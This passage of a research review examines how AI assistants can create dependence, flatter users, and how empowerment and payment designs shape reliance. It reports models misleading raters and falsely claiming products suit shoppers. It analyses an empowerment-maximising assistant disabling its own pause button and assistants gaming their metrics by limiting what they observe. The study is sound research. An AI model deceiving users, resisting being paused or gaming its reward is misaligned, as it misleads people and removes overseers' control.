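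It is hard to show what causes dependence by asking people about it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Feeling dependent correlated with frequent use (0.53) and with being drawn in by the chatbot's validation (0.35). Validation might cause dependence, or people who already feel dependent might value it more. People who called themselves dependent also did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot people were given had no significant effect. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but again the causation could run either way.

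Flattery does not always win people over or distort their decisions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found users who complained that they could no longer trust ChatGPT's judgement, though such complaints made up only about 1% of the discussions it analysed. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's behaviour less polarised on average.

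### What the provider gains from retention

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) includes a simple model of how flattery can keep people using an assistant that serves them badly. The probability that someone uses it is

P = exp(−γ(1 − s)d²)

d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's model of them, γ is how strongly people react to that distance, and s, between 0 and 1, is how far sycophancy hides it. Suppose γd² = 1. Without sycophancy, the person uses the assistant 37% of the time. With s = 0.9, this rises to 90%. To get the same increase honestly, the provider would have to cut d² by nine-tenths. If flattery is cheaper than that, a provider paid for use will prefer it. The formula is an assumption, though, and the paper doesn't estimate s from real people.

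Wanting to keep people can also make a provider treat them better. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), a provider decides at each query whether to show an advertisement, and the person decides whether to stay. The provider shows one only if the immediate revenue is worth more than keeping the person by not showing it. Because the person might leave, the provider shows fewer advertisements, so someone who found it hard to leave would presumably see more.

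*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, describes how attachment can weaken a user's threat to switch services. One person said they could recreate their companion on another service, but it wouldn't feel like the same one. Such attachment gives the company more power over prices and access.

Competition between providers might help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a person who sees how each provider's assistant will behave and then picks one. Under certain conditions on the providers' interests, the person does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant. But real people can't see in advance how an assistant will behave, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most participants chose the flattering assistant after a short trial.

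Suppose someone has ten problems a week and brings the assistant only those they can't solve. If they can solve four, the assistant gets six requests. An assistant that never teaches them anything keeps getting six, and they are no less capable than if they had never used it. But if they get out of practice and can solve only one, the assistant gets nine. A provider paid per request therefore has an incentive to create dependence, because it earns more when the person loses skill.

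The existence of an incentive does not show that any assistant acts on it. For an assistant to learn to do so, training would have to produce behaviour that weakens people by chance, then link it to requests that arrive weeks later. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, training produced manipulation that was rewarded within one or two turns, but it became unstable when they tried conversations of up to ten turns. A company could still end up with an assistant that weakens people without such training, for instance by keeping whichever version of its product people return to most.

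None of these studies shows an assistant making people less capable so that they keep coming back. The evidence for sycophancy is stronger, because models flatter people and people reward it. But Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of the flattery comes from training on feedback and how much from the text the models learned from.

### Asking someone else, or asking later

One reply is that developers can use third parties' approval instead of the person's own immediate approval, as RLHF often does with paid raters. Williams and colleagues agree that this makes targeting harder, since the model usually knows nothing about the rater and can't adapt to individual weaknesses. But it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. The filter in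 Williams and colleagues' experiments was also a third party, and it failed in the ways described above.

Developers can also wait for the outcome before collecting feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback given after a simulated purchase. The assistant could see each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to claim that products met the shopper's requirements when they didn't. With delayed feedback, the rater learned something about how the purchase had turned out before rating the assistant. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the assistant had told the shopper, so the assistant couldn't improve it by raising expectations.

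Language models gave the feedback in training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the results with 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it didn't meet the shopper's requirement and up to 1 if it met it at a good price. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
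| Average score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on ratings, because people liked the two assistants almost equally until they found out what they had bought.

This is strong evidence for waiting when a clear outcome arrives soon. Here, one fact about a product determined the outcome, and participants saw it within minutes. But dependence may build up over months, and the person may never find out how they would have done without the assistant.

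Delayed feedback also helps only if it measures the right thing. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, that is rewarded for signs of longer sessions and return visits. These signs cover more than the next click, but a person who can't stop using the site would also show them.

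Asking people directly whether they are glad they used the assistant avoids this, but they answer after the assistant has had a chance to change their taste. In the two-evening example, someone shown clips would look back and rate them 10 + 10 = 20, while someone shown essays would rate them 5 + 5 = 10. Waiting until the end to ask would strengthen the assistant's incentive to change the person's taste.

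## Rewarding the assistant for the person's control over outcomes

An assistant rewarded for approval can gain by changing what the person approves of, and an assistant that infers the person's goal can get it wrong. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by rewarding the assistant for the person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005 for an agent acting alone. Later work applied it to the person an assistant is helping.

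### Four doors

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel, with the person's action as the message sent and the later state as the message received. The channel's capacity is the most information, in bits, that the later state could carry about the action:

E(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the person's action, or sequence of actions, starting from state s. S′ is the state that follows, and H measures uncertainty. The maximum is over every way the person might choose their actions. H(S′) is large when many outcomes are possible, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

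Suppose the person is in a hall with four doors to four different rooms, and has to try one door. If the doors are unlocked, the person can bring about any of four outcomes, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the doors are locked, the person stays in the hall whichever door they try, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. It would also be 0 if the doors were unlocked but each led to a room picked at random, because the person couldn't choose between the outcomes.

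An assistant with the keys therefore gains 2 bits by unlocking all four doors, even if it doesn't know which room the person wants. If it has time to unlock only two, it gets log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for two rooms and the hall. The reward is the same whichever two doors it unlocks, even if the person is already walking towards a different one.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", added the person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward:

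R = R_task + c × E

R_task covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. In the first test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
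| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal failed when it moved a block onto the true goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave it no further evidence. The assistant that maximised the person's empowerment avoided this failure, but took nearly twice as many steps as one that inferred the goal from a good list of possible goals.

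Calculating empowerment was too slow for a game with real people, so Du and colleagues used a rough proxy. From each state, they simulated ten random runs and measured how much the final positions varied. This stands in for H(S′) but leaves out H(S′ | A), so the proxy would be high even if random gusts of wind, rather than the person's actions, scattered the final positions.

A teleoperation study tested the proxy with 20 people, who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site. An automatic copilot could override their controls but couldn't see the site. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained on the empowerment bonus and 17% with one trained without it. The copilot trained on the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft. People agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher with it, at 4.7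 against 3.6 out of 7, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Participants flew alone only in practice beforehand, so the study can't show whether having a copilot made them better or worse at flying alone.

### Estimating control from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the random simulations with an estimate learned from play. They use what they call effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves instead of on the behaviour that would give the highest score. The assistant's reward at each step is approximately

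log [P(s⁺ | s, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s)]

where s⁺ is a state reached some time later. The ratio compares how likely that state was given the person's action with how likely it was whatever they did. If someone tries the four doors equally often, entering room 3 after choosing door 3 gives log₂ (1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. If they always choose door 3, it gives log₂ (1 ÷ 1) = 0, although the doors are just as unlocked. Effective empowerment therefore needs variation in what the person does.

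The method uses contrastive learning to train a network to distinguish the states that actually followed from states taken from other moments. The network does this with and without the person's action as an input, and the difference between the two scores estimates the logarithm above, up to a constant.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a noisily rational person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person can reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is very strong, since people are usually more likely to want some states than others.

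In the grid task with more blocks, this method clearly beat Du and colleagues' proxy, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. In the most cramped kitchen of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it scored 91, against 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the person's reward. All the people in these tests were simulated. The random assistant's higher score also suggests that the reward-inferring assistant was a weak competitor.

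### Deciding when to stop writing

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code. At each turn the assistant proposes some text, and the person accepts or rejects it, then continues typing. When the next few words are predictable, typing them gives the person little control over the program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the person has a real choice to make.

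To find that point, a language model estimates the probability of the text that comes next in an existing program. The rule selects the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

The assistant extends a suggestion only while the probability of the whole continuation stays above 2^(−η). With η = 0.32, the value used in the simulated tests, the threshold is about 0.80. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.5, the running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.89 and 0.45, so the suggestion stops after the third piece. Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to produce continuations cut off in this way. The training required no ratings, though a language model, not people, generated the 4,138 training programs.

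The rule measures how unpredictable the person's next action is, but this unpredictability is only an upper limit on how much the action affects the future. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant will sometimes leave the person a choice that hardly matters.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant on Python problems, with η increased to 4. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with a comparison assistant, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

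| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. The benefit seems to have been fewer interruptions and less to undo, but the comparison doesn't show that people solved more problems. Everyone worked alone first, so it also doesn't show how well they would do without the assistant afterwards.

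### Options that get in the way

Keeping a person's options open can conflict with helping them finish what they want to do. When Du and colleagues put too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing would have ended the pilot's control over where the craft went. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that protected those choices would be working against the family.

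One reply is to keep the weight small, as Du and colleagues did with c = 0.001. Another is to weight each possible goal by the probability that the person has it, as Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. As the assistant learned more about the person's goals, it would move from keeping every option open towards ordinary assistance. This seems sensible, but the assistant would again have to guess the person's goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

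Empowerment can also reward control that is useless to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two assistants over three steps. The first gives the person seven switches unrelated to their four possible goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would provide the switches and block every goal.

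Heitzig and Potham's alternative measure avoids this by counting goals instead of states:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, discounted for delay, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable success. Guaranteed access to four goals scores 2 bits, and the switches add nothing. The measure also accounts for mistakes, which become more likely as a menu gets longer. When ζ = 2 and the person is noisily rational with β = 2, the best menu has about six options, whereas channel capacity always increases with more options. However, someone has to write the list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant could exploit its influence over that list.

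An assistant might also raise its score by limiting what it observes. Myers and colleagues mention this risk but don't work through a case. Suppose that, in the four-door example, the person always takes the door they are facing. An assistant that sees which way they face can predict their choice, so their effective empowerment is 0. If it stops looking at them until they choose, all four doors seem equally likely and the estimate rises to 2 bits, though the person has no more control than before. The designer could prevent this by calculating the reward from a fixed set of observations that the assistant can't alter.

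### Control taken from someone else

Even a correct measure of one person's control leaves out everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on 5 × 5 grids containing the person being helped, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left them with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened.

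| What the assistant could do | Maximising the person's empowerment | Inferring the person's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Others narrowed a passage and blocked it. Assistants that inferred goals did no better, and they did far worse when they could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the other assistants' calculations already assumed the bystander would move at random.

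The comparison with a random assistant makes some of these cases look worse than they are. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident, so leaving it alone counted as disempowerment.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the person being helped reached their own goals significantly less often. A plain sum also doesn't reflect how control is divided, since 2 bits each and 4 bits for one person and none for the other both add up to 4. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that gives more weight to whoever has the least control. With its inequality setting at 1, the equal split scores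 1 and the unequal one about −0.1. They have not yet tested the formula in practice.

### Control that lasts only while the assistant is there

Empowerment, as these studies define it, includes control that the person would lose without the assistant, because the assistant's policy is part of the channel between the person's actions and the outcomes. In the hall, the person has 2 bits of empowerment whether the assistant gives them the keys or keeps the keys and opens whichever door they ask for, so the assistant earns the same reward either way. If the assistant is then switched off, a person who has the keys still has 2 bits, while a person who relied on the assistant to open the doors has 0.

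Dependence can give the assistant a reason to resist being paused. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that maximises their measure of the person's power and can disable its own pause button. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant running and 90 without it. The assistant leaves the button working only if the chance that the person will press it at each step is below about 1 in 11. This limit is lower when the person would lose more power during a pause.

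To measure the control that the person keeps, the designer would first have to calculate it with the assistant switched off, using the do-nothing policy π₀. That would distinguish the two people in the hall, but it would not detect a loss of skill, because channel capacity includes every action the person could physically take. Someone who has the keys but has forgotten how to use them still gets 2 bits. The calculation would therefore also need a model of what this person can manage alone and how help changes it. The reward would then be close to a reward for independent performance, except that it would cover many possible goals instead of one task.

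Heitzig and Potham suggest the smaller change of making the assistant plan as if it might stop working at any time. Suppose that handing over the keys reduces the person's control from 2 bits to 1 today, because copying them takes time, but leaves the person with 2 bits on each of the next ten days even if the assistant fails, for a total of 21. If the assistant keeps the keys and opens the doors itself, the expected total is 22 − 20q, where q is the probability that it fails tonight. Handing over the keys is therefore better when q is above 5%. A designer could set the assumed risk higher than the real one to discourage dependence even on a very reliable assistant. But this works only for losses included in the assistant's model of the person. If the person's skill never fades in that model, the assistant will hand over the keys without considering whether the person remembers how to use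 them.

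## Experiments on pay and the division of work

Approval and empowerment are rewards for the assistant, but researchers have also kept the assistant's reward fixed and varied the person's pay, how much of the work the assistant leaves them, or who can initiate help. People respond to all of these changes, often for reasons the experimenter's reward does not account for, such as wanting to save effort or get a fair share of the points.

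### A bonus for solving it yourself

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw a label suggested by an image classifier and how confident the classifier was. They could accept the label or go to a second screen, which no longer showed the suggestion, and pick from all 16 categories themselves. They had five minutes for 30 photographs. Ten were hard for people but the classifier got them right, ten were easy for people but the classifier got them wrong, and on the other ten the two did about equally well.

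Let r be the pay for a correct answer, B the bonus for getting it right alone, and c the value of the time and effort that solving takes. If the assistant is right with probability p_A and the person with probability p_H, accepting earns r × p_A on average and solving earns (r + B) × p_H − c. Someone who maximises their pay, after subtracting effort, should accept when

p_A ≥ p_H + (B × p_H − c) / r

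(In the general version, a fine for wrong answers is added to r in the denominator, but this experiment had no fines.)

The table shows the rule applied to the three payment schemes, assuming that the person would be right 75% of the time and that solving is as burdensome to them as losing 1p. Sixty people worked under each scheme.

| Scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for solving alone | Accept if the assistant's chance of being right is at least |
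|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | None | 58% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p | Never accept |
| Targeted bonus, assistant unsure | 3p | 6p | Never accept |
| Targeted bonus, assistant confident | 3p | None | 42% |

Under the baseline scheme, this person should accept a label that has a 60% chance of being right, even though they would be more accurate on their own. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance and blame the pay scheme, since even a rational person would behave this way. An employer who cares only about accuracy would also call it overreliance. But it isn't a mistake for the person, because the effort they save is worth more to them than the accuracy they lose.

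A bonus of c / p_H, here 1.33p, would exactly cancel the effect of effort. The fixed bonus of 3p is more than twice that. Holstein and colleagues chose it by assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds. At that speed, someone who solved every image would finish only 15 and earn as much as someone who accepted every label. But people with the fixed bonus finished 27 images on average, at about 11 seconds each, while solving most of them, so the bonus made solving pay much better than intended.

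| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the assistant does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the label. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they reported a higher mental load.

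The gains in accuracy are less certain than the paper suggests. The targeted bonus improved overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, and accuracy on the images that suit people by 0.25. With 60 people in each group, neither gain would be significant on an ordinary t-test. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, apparently because its test gives some people's scores more weight and then counts the weights as if they were extra participants. The fall in accepted labels is more than one standard deviation, which would be significant even on an ordinary t-test.

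In the last row of the table, which covers images where the assistant does better, people accepted 73% of labels under the baseline scheme but only 30% with the fixed bonus, yet their accuracy went up. They probably copied the assistant's labels. The bonus went to anyone who chose to solve the image and got it right, even if they entered the label they had seen on the previous screen. With the fixed bonus, copying a correct label earned 6p and accepting it earned 3p. Someone who maximises pay and doesn't mind an extra click should therefore never accept a label when there is a bonus, however good the assistant is.

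A rough calculation supports this. The assistant was right on all ten of these images, so everyone who accepted its label was correct. Excluding them, the people who chose to solve were right about 30% of the time under the baseline scheme and about 77% of the time with the fixed bonus. A bonus of a few pence could hardly have made people that much better at labelling the images themselves. Across all images, "solved" answers that matched the assistant's label rose from 17% to 45%. Some of those matches were honest agreement, but several participants said they had copied the assistant's label for the money. The fall in accepted labels therefore overstates how much less people relied on the assistant.

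### Fines for wrong answers

Paying for accuracy avoids the copying problem, because the payment doesn't depend on how the person reached the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in a setting where relying on the assistant was nearly always a mistake. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. The researchers chose details that would lead their language model to make up an answer. Participants could always say that they didn't know.

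In three of the five experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They should therefore have answered only if they had a better than even chance of being right. These are the results of the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question:

| | No assistant | Assistant on request |
|---|---|---|
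| Said "I don't know", no payments | 32% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know", with payments | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no payments | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, with payments | 27% | 16% |

The payments reduced reliance. People asked the assistant about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more of them right. But they still answered far too often. With every remaining answer counted as wrong, people lost about 6 cents per question with the assistant and about half a cent without it. In another of the experiments, which had no payments, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when the assistant was available.

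Few assistants are nearly always wrong, so these figures are a poor guide to the harm a typical one does. They do show that people can rely on an assistant even when doing so loses them money. The calculation about effort can't explain this, because asking took more effort than saying "I don't know".

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve the accuracy of raters who had AI assistance or reduce their overreliance on it. Raters without assistance were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, so they may already have been trying about as hard as they could.

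### A partner that leaves something to do

The assistant in these experiments only gives advice. An assistant that can also act can take work the person wanted to do. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this in a game where a person and an assistant catch moving targets for a shared score. Targets are worth up to 15 points, and each disappears once either player catches it. The person clicks on a target to send their character to intercept it.

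Each of the 287 participants played with two of five assistants and then said which they preferred. They did this once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. The percentages are how often people chose each assistant over the other one they played with.

| Assistant | How it picks targets | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the best sequence of up to three, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
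| Omit | Does the same, but skips targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before picking each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant assistant scored the most points itself, and people scored the fewest when playing with it. With few targets, its teams scored the highest and Omit's were close behind. With many targets, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Skipping the person's targets therefore seems to lower the team score very little, if at all, while making people about three times as likely to choose the assistant. A reward for the assistant's own points, like the reward for its own blocks in Minecraft, would favour the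 Ignorant assistant.

Mayer and colleagues then looked at which features of a game predicted people's choices. People preferred assistants whose scores were closer to their own, and minded being behind more than being ahead. Neither the person's score nor the assistant's had a noticeable effect by itself. When targets were scarce, people also disliked assistants that caught targets the person was already chasing.

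Suppose someone values the team score but subtracts w points for each point of difference between the players. With one assistant the team scores 60, of which the assistant gets 40 and the person 20. With another it scores 58, split 30 and 28. The person prefers the second assistant if

58 − 2w > 60 − 20w

which means w is above about 0.11. Even a mild dislike of inequality is enough to outweigh a small loss of points.

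The evidence that people want a meaningful share of the work is good but indirect. The researchers varied how the assistants picked targets, but did not vary the gap in scores independently. The Ignorant assistant both outscored people and got in their way, and either could have put them off. People also don't simply want as many points as possible for themselves. When there were many targets, they scored highest alongside the Bottom-Feeder, but usually chose the other assistant. They also rated the Bottom-Feeder less competent then, because chasing low-value targets was a waste of time. A partner that leaves work to the person still has to do something useful. Participants received a flat $5, so choosing a more considerate partner cost them no money.

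Enjoyment may matter as much as fairness. *What Can I Do for You* (2026) compared kinds of help in virtual reality games. Players had the lowest workload when an assistant played on their behalf, but they rated their enjoyment and autonomy much lower than when they interacted with the assistant. Some said it was no longer really a game. People would presumably feel differently about a chore. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) found that, when people divided tasks between a person and an AI, they gave more weight to how unpleasant a task was than to how pleasant it was. An assistant that split every task equally, or took all the work it could do better, would not account for this.

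### Help on request or after a pause

Another part of the person's role is deciding when help begins. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, compared two ways of starting it in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. They divided 66 people equally between three groups:

- One group had no help.
- The button group could ask for a chosen number of moves at any time.
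- The timer group decided before each puzzle how long they would have to be idle before the assistant stepped in, and how many moves it would then make.

Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent per second and 5 cents for each move the assistant made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus. The assistant always followed the shortest solution and took between half a second and a second per move, so each of its moves cost about 6 cents in total. Asking for help was therefore worthwhile if the person would have needed more than about six seconds to make the same progress.

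Participants could leave everything to the assistant, but this was expensive. A puzzle that needed 18 moves would have cost about $1.05. One that needed 49 would have cost nearly the whole budget, and one that needed 55 could not be finished this way. Participants didn't know how many moves a puzzle needed, so they couldn't calculate the cost in advance.

Both groups with an assistant wasted fewer moves than the group without one but, on average, got no further with the puzzles, even though they were paying for the assistant's moves. The timer group also finished with significantly less money than the group without an assistant. The button group showed a similar difference, but it was not significant.

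Players performed similarly with the two kinds of help and used the assistant a similar amount, at 24 moves per assisted puzzle with the button and 21 with the timer. The timer group waited longer before getting help, an average of 7.3 seconds compared with 4.7 for the button group, which added less than 3 cents each time.

The timer group rated its assistant higher than the button group did, both for helpfulness (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7) and for the quality and amount of help (4.8 against 3.8). These differences were significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or how much progress they had made. With only 22 people in each group, this is suggestive evidence that people like help that arrives when they are stuck. Only the button group could change the number of moves during a puzzle, so the groups differed in more than who started the help.

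People who used more help tended to rate the assistant more highly. Luo and colleagues suggest a cycle in which early success makes people trust the assistant and rely on it more, even when its help isn't worth the price. That is plausible, but one short session can't show whether trust or reliance came first.

People also differ in the kind of help they want. In the group without an assistant, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves said they would want help on request. Five of the nine who worked by trial and error would have liked help after failed attempts. Most of the group wanted small nudges, often just a single move.

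Letting people decide when to ask does not protect them from bad advice. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the assistant's answer appeared automatically. With payments, people said "I don't know" 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time. The figures were similar, at 8% and 16%, in the experiment where people had to ask for the answer. The comparison is only approximate because these were separate experiments, but when people had to ask, most did so for most questions.

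### When a good score hides poor teamwork

A team score does not show how much each player contributed, so a flat score could mean that a person learned nothing or that their learning made no difference to the total. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds of the cooking game Overcooked, either with another person or with an assistant trained by playing with copies of itself. Pairs of people improved steadily, but the 23 people who played with the assistant showed no significant improvement in their team scores. McDonald and Gonzalez think these people probably learned too, but that the assistant could do most of the cooking alone, which hid their progress. They present the study as a demonstration of their software, so it is not strong evidence about learning.

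Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose counting how often the players depend on each other's actions. They describe each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which

effects of the first ⊆ conditions for the second

If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action makes "onion on counter" true and the second requires it. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players aren't just passing it back and forth, meaning that the giver doesn't get the object back in the same state and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before.

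Biswas and colleagues tested four assistants that other researchers had trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, neither player could make soup without the other. In the other, either player could do everything. Here are the average results with real people, with the kitchen where cooperation was optional first and the one where it was required second:

| Assistant | Team score | Constructive interdependences | Person's offers not taken up |
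|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 / 57 | 1.9 / 11.4 | 70% / 38% |
| MEP | 50 / 44 | 0.9 / 8.7 | 82% / 40% |
| HSP | 41 / 61 | 1.4 / 12.1 | 81% / 41% |
| FCP | 23 / 35 | 1.0 / 7.1 | 98% / 37% |

The score correlated strongly with how much the players depended on each other when cooperation was required (0.81), but only weakly when it was optional (0.19). For example, two assistants, COLE and HSP, were each paired with a copy of themselves in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Both pairs scored 120, but one had about 10 constructive interdependences and the other fewer than 2.

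An "offer" is any action that the other player could build on, such as putting down an onion. People may sometimes put one down just to free their hands, so the last column probably exaggerates how often the assistants ignored a real attempt to cooperate. The results are clearer with a scripted partner that only put onions on the counter for the assistant to use. HSP and FCP took up none of these offers, and COLE missed 89% of them.

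Low interdependence isn't always a problem, though. Two cooks who make separate soups and keep out of each other's way would score zero, but so would a pair in which one cooks and the other watches, so the measure alone can't show that one player is doing everything. A simple additional test would be to replace the person with a player who stands still. If the team score barely changes, the person was hardly needed.

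Biswas and colleagues also tried training assistants on the usual reward plus 0.3 times a reward for constructive interdependences. These interdependences became more common, and the task score stayed about the same. The researchers have not yet reported what people think of the resulting assistants. An assistant standing next to the pot could exploit the added reward by putting an onion on the counter for the person to add, even though this handover would save no work. The rule against passing objects back and forth would not prevent this.

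### Rewards the experimenter did not set

In most of these experiments, the person's reward is money or points chosen by the researchers, but people also responded to things other than the reward, so the sizes of the effects are hard to apply elsewhere. The choice of bonus can also affect the result. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing such payments, points out that researchers who pay extra for being right when the AI is wrong are encouraging the behaviour they want to measure.

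The reasoning about effort should carry over better. Many employees get the same salary however carefully they check a particular decision, so r is close to zero. Under the rule, they should accept almost anything the assistant suggests if nothing else rewards care. Professional pride and fear of blame for mistakes encourage people to check, but short online experiments capture neither motive very well.

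The payment rule also leaves out the value of practice. Suppose solving an image alone improves the person's later work by an amount worth 2p today. Under the baseline scheme in the table, they should then accept only if the assistant is at least 92% likely to be right, rather than 58%. These experiments don't show how much practice is worth, because none measured how well people did after the help ended.

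## Experiments that take the assistant away

Several groups have tested for dependence by switching the assistant off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of randomised experiments, with 1,222 people. After a session of 10 to 15 minutes, people who had used an AI assistant solved fewer problems alone than people who hadn't, and in two of the experiments they gave up significantly more often. Other studies found smaller effects or none, and few followed anyone for longer than a session.

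### Why a drop in scores proves nothing

Suppose someone solves 60% of problems alone, 95% with an assistant, and 70% once the assistant is switched off. Their unaided score has risen by 10 points. The 25-point drop from their assisted score shows only that the assistant was useful.

Whether the help held them back depends on how they would have done without it. If similar people who practised alone went from 60% to 80%, the help cost this person 10 points. If those people only reached 65%, it gained them 5. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to estimate is

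J(π_helped, π₀) − J(π_unhelped, π₀)

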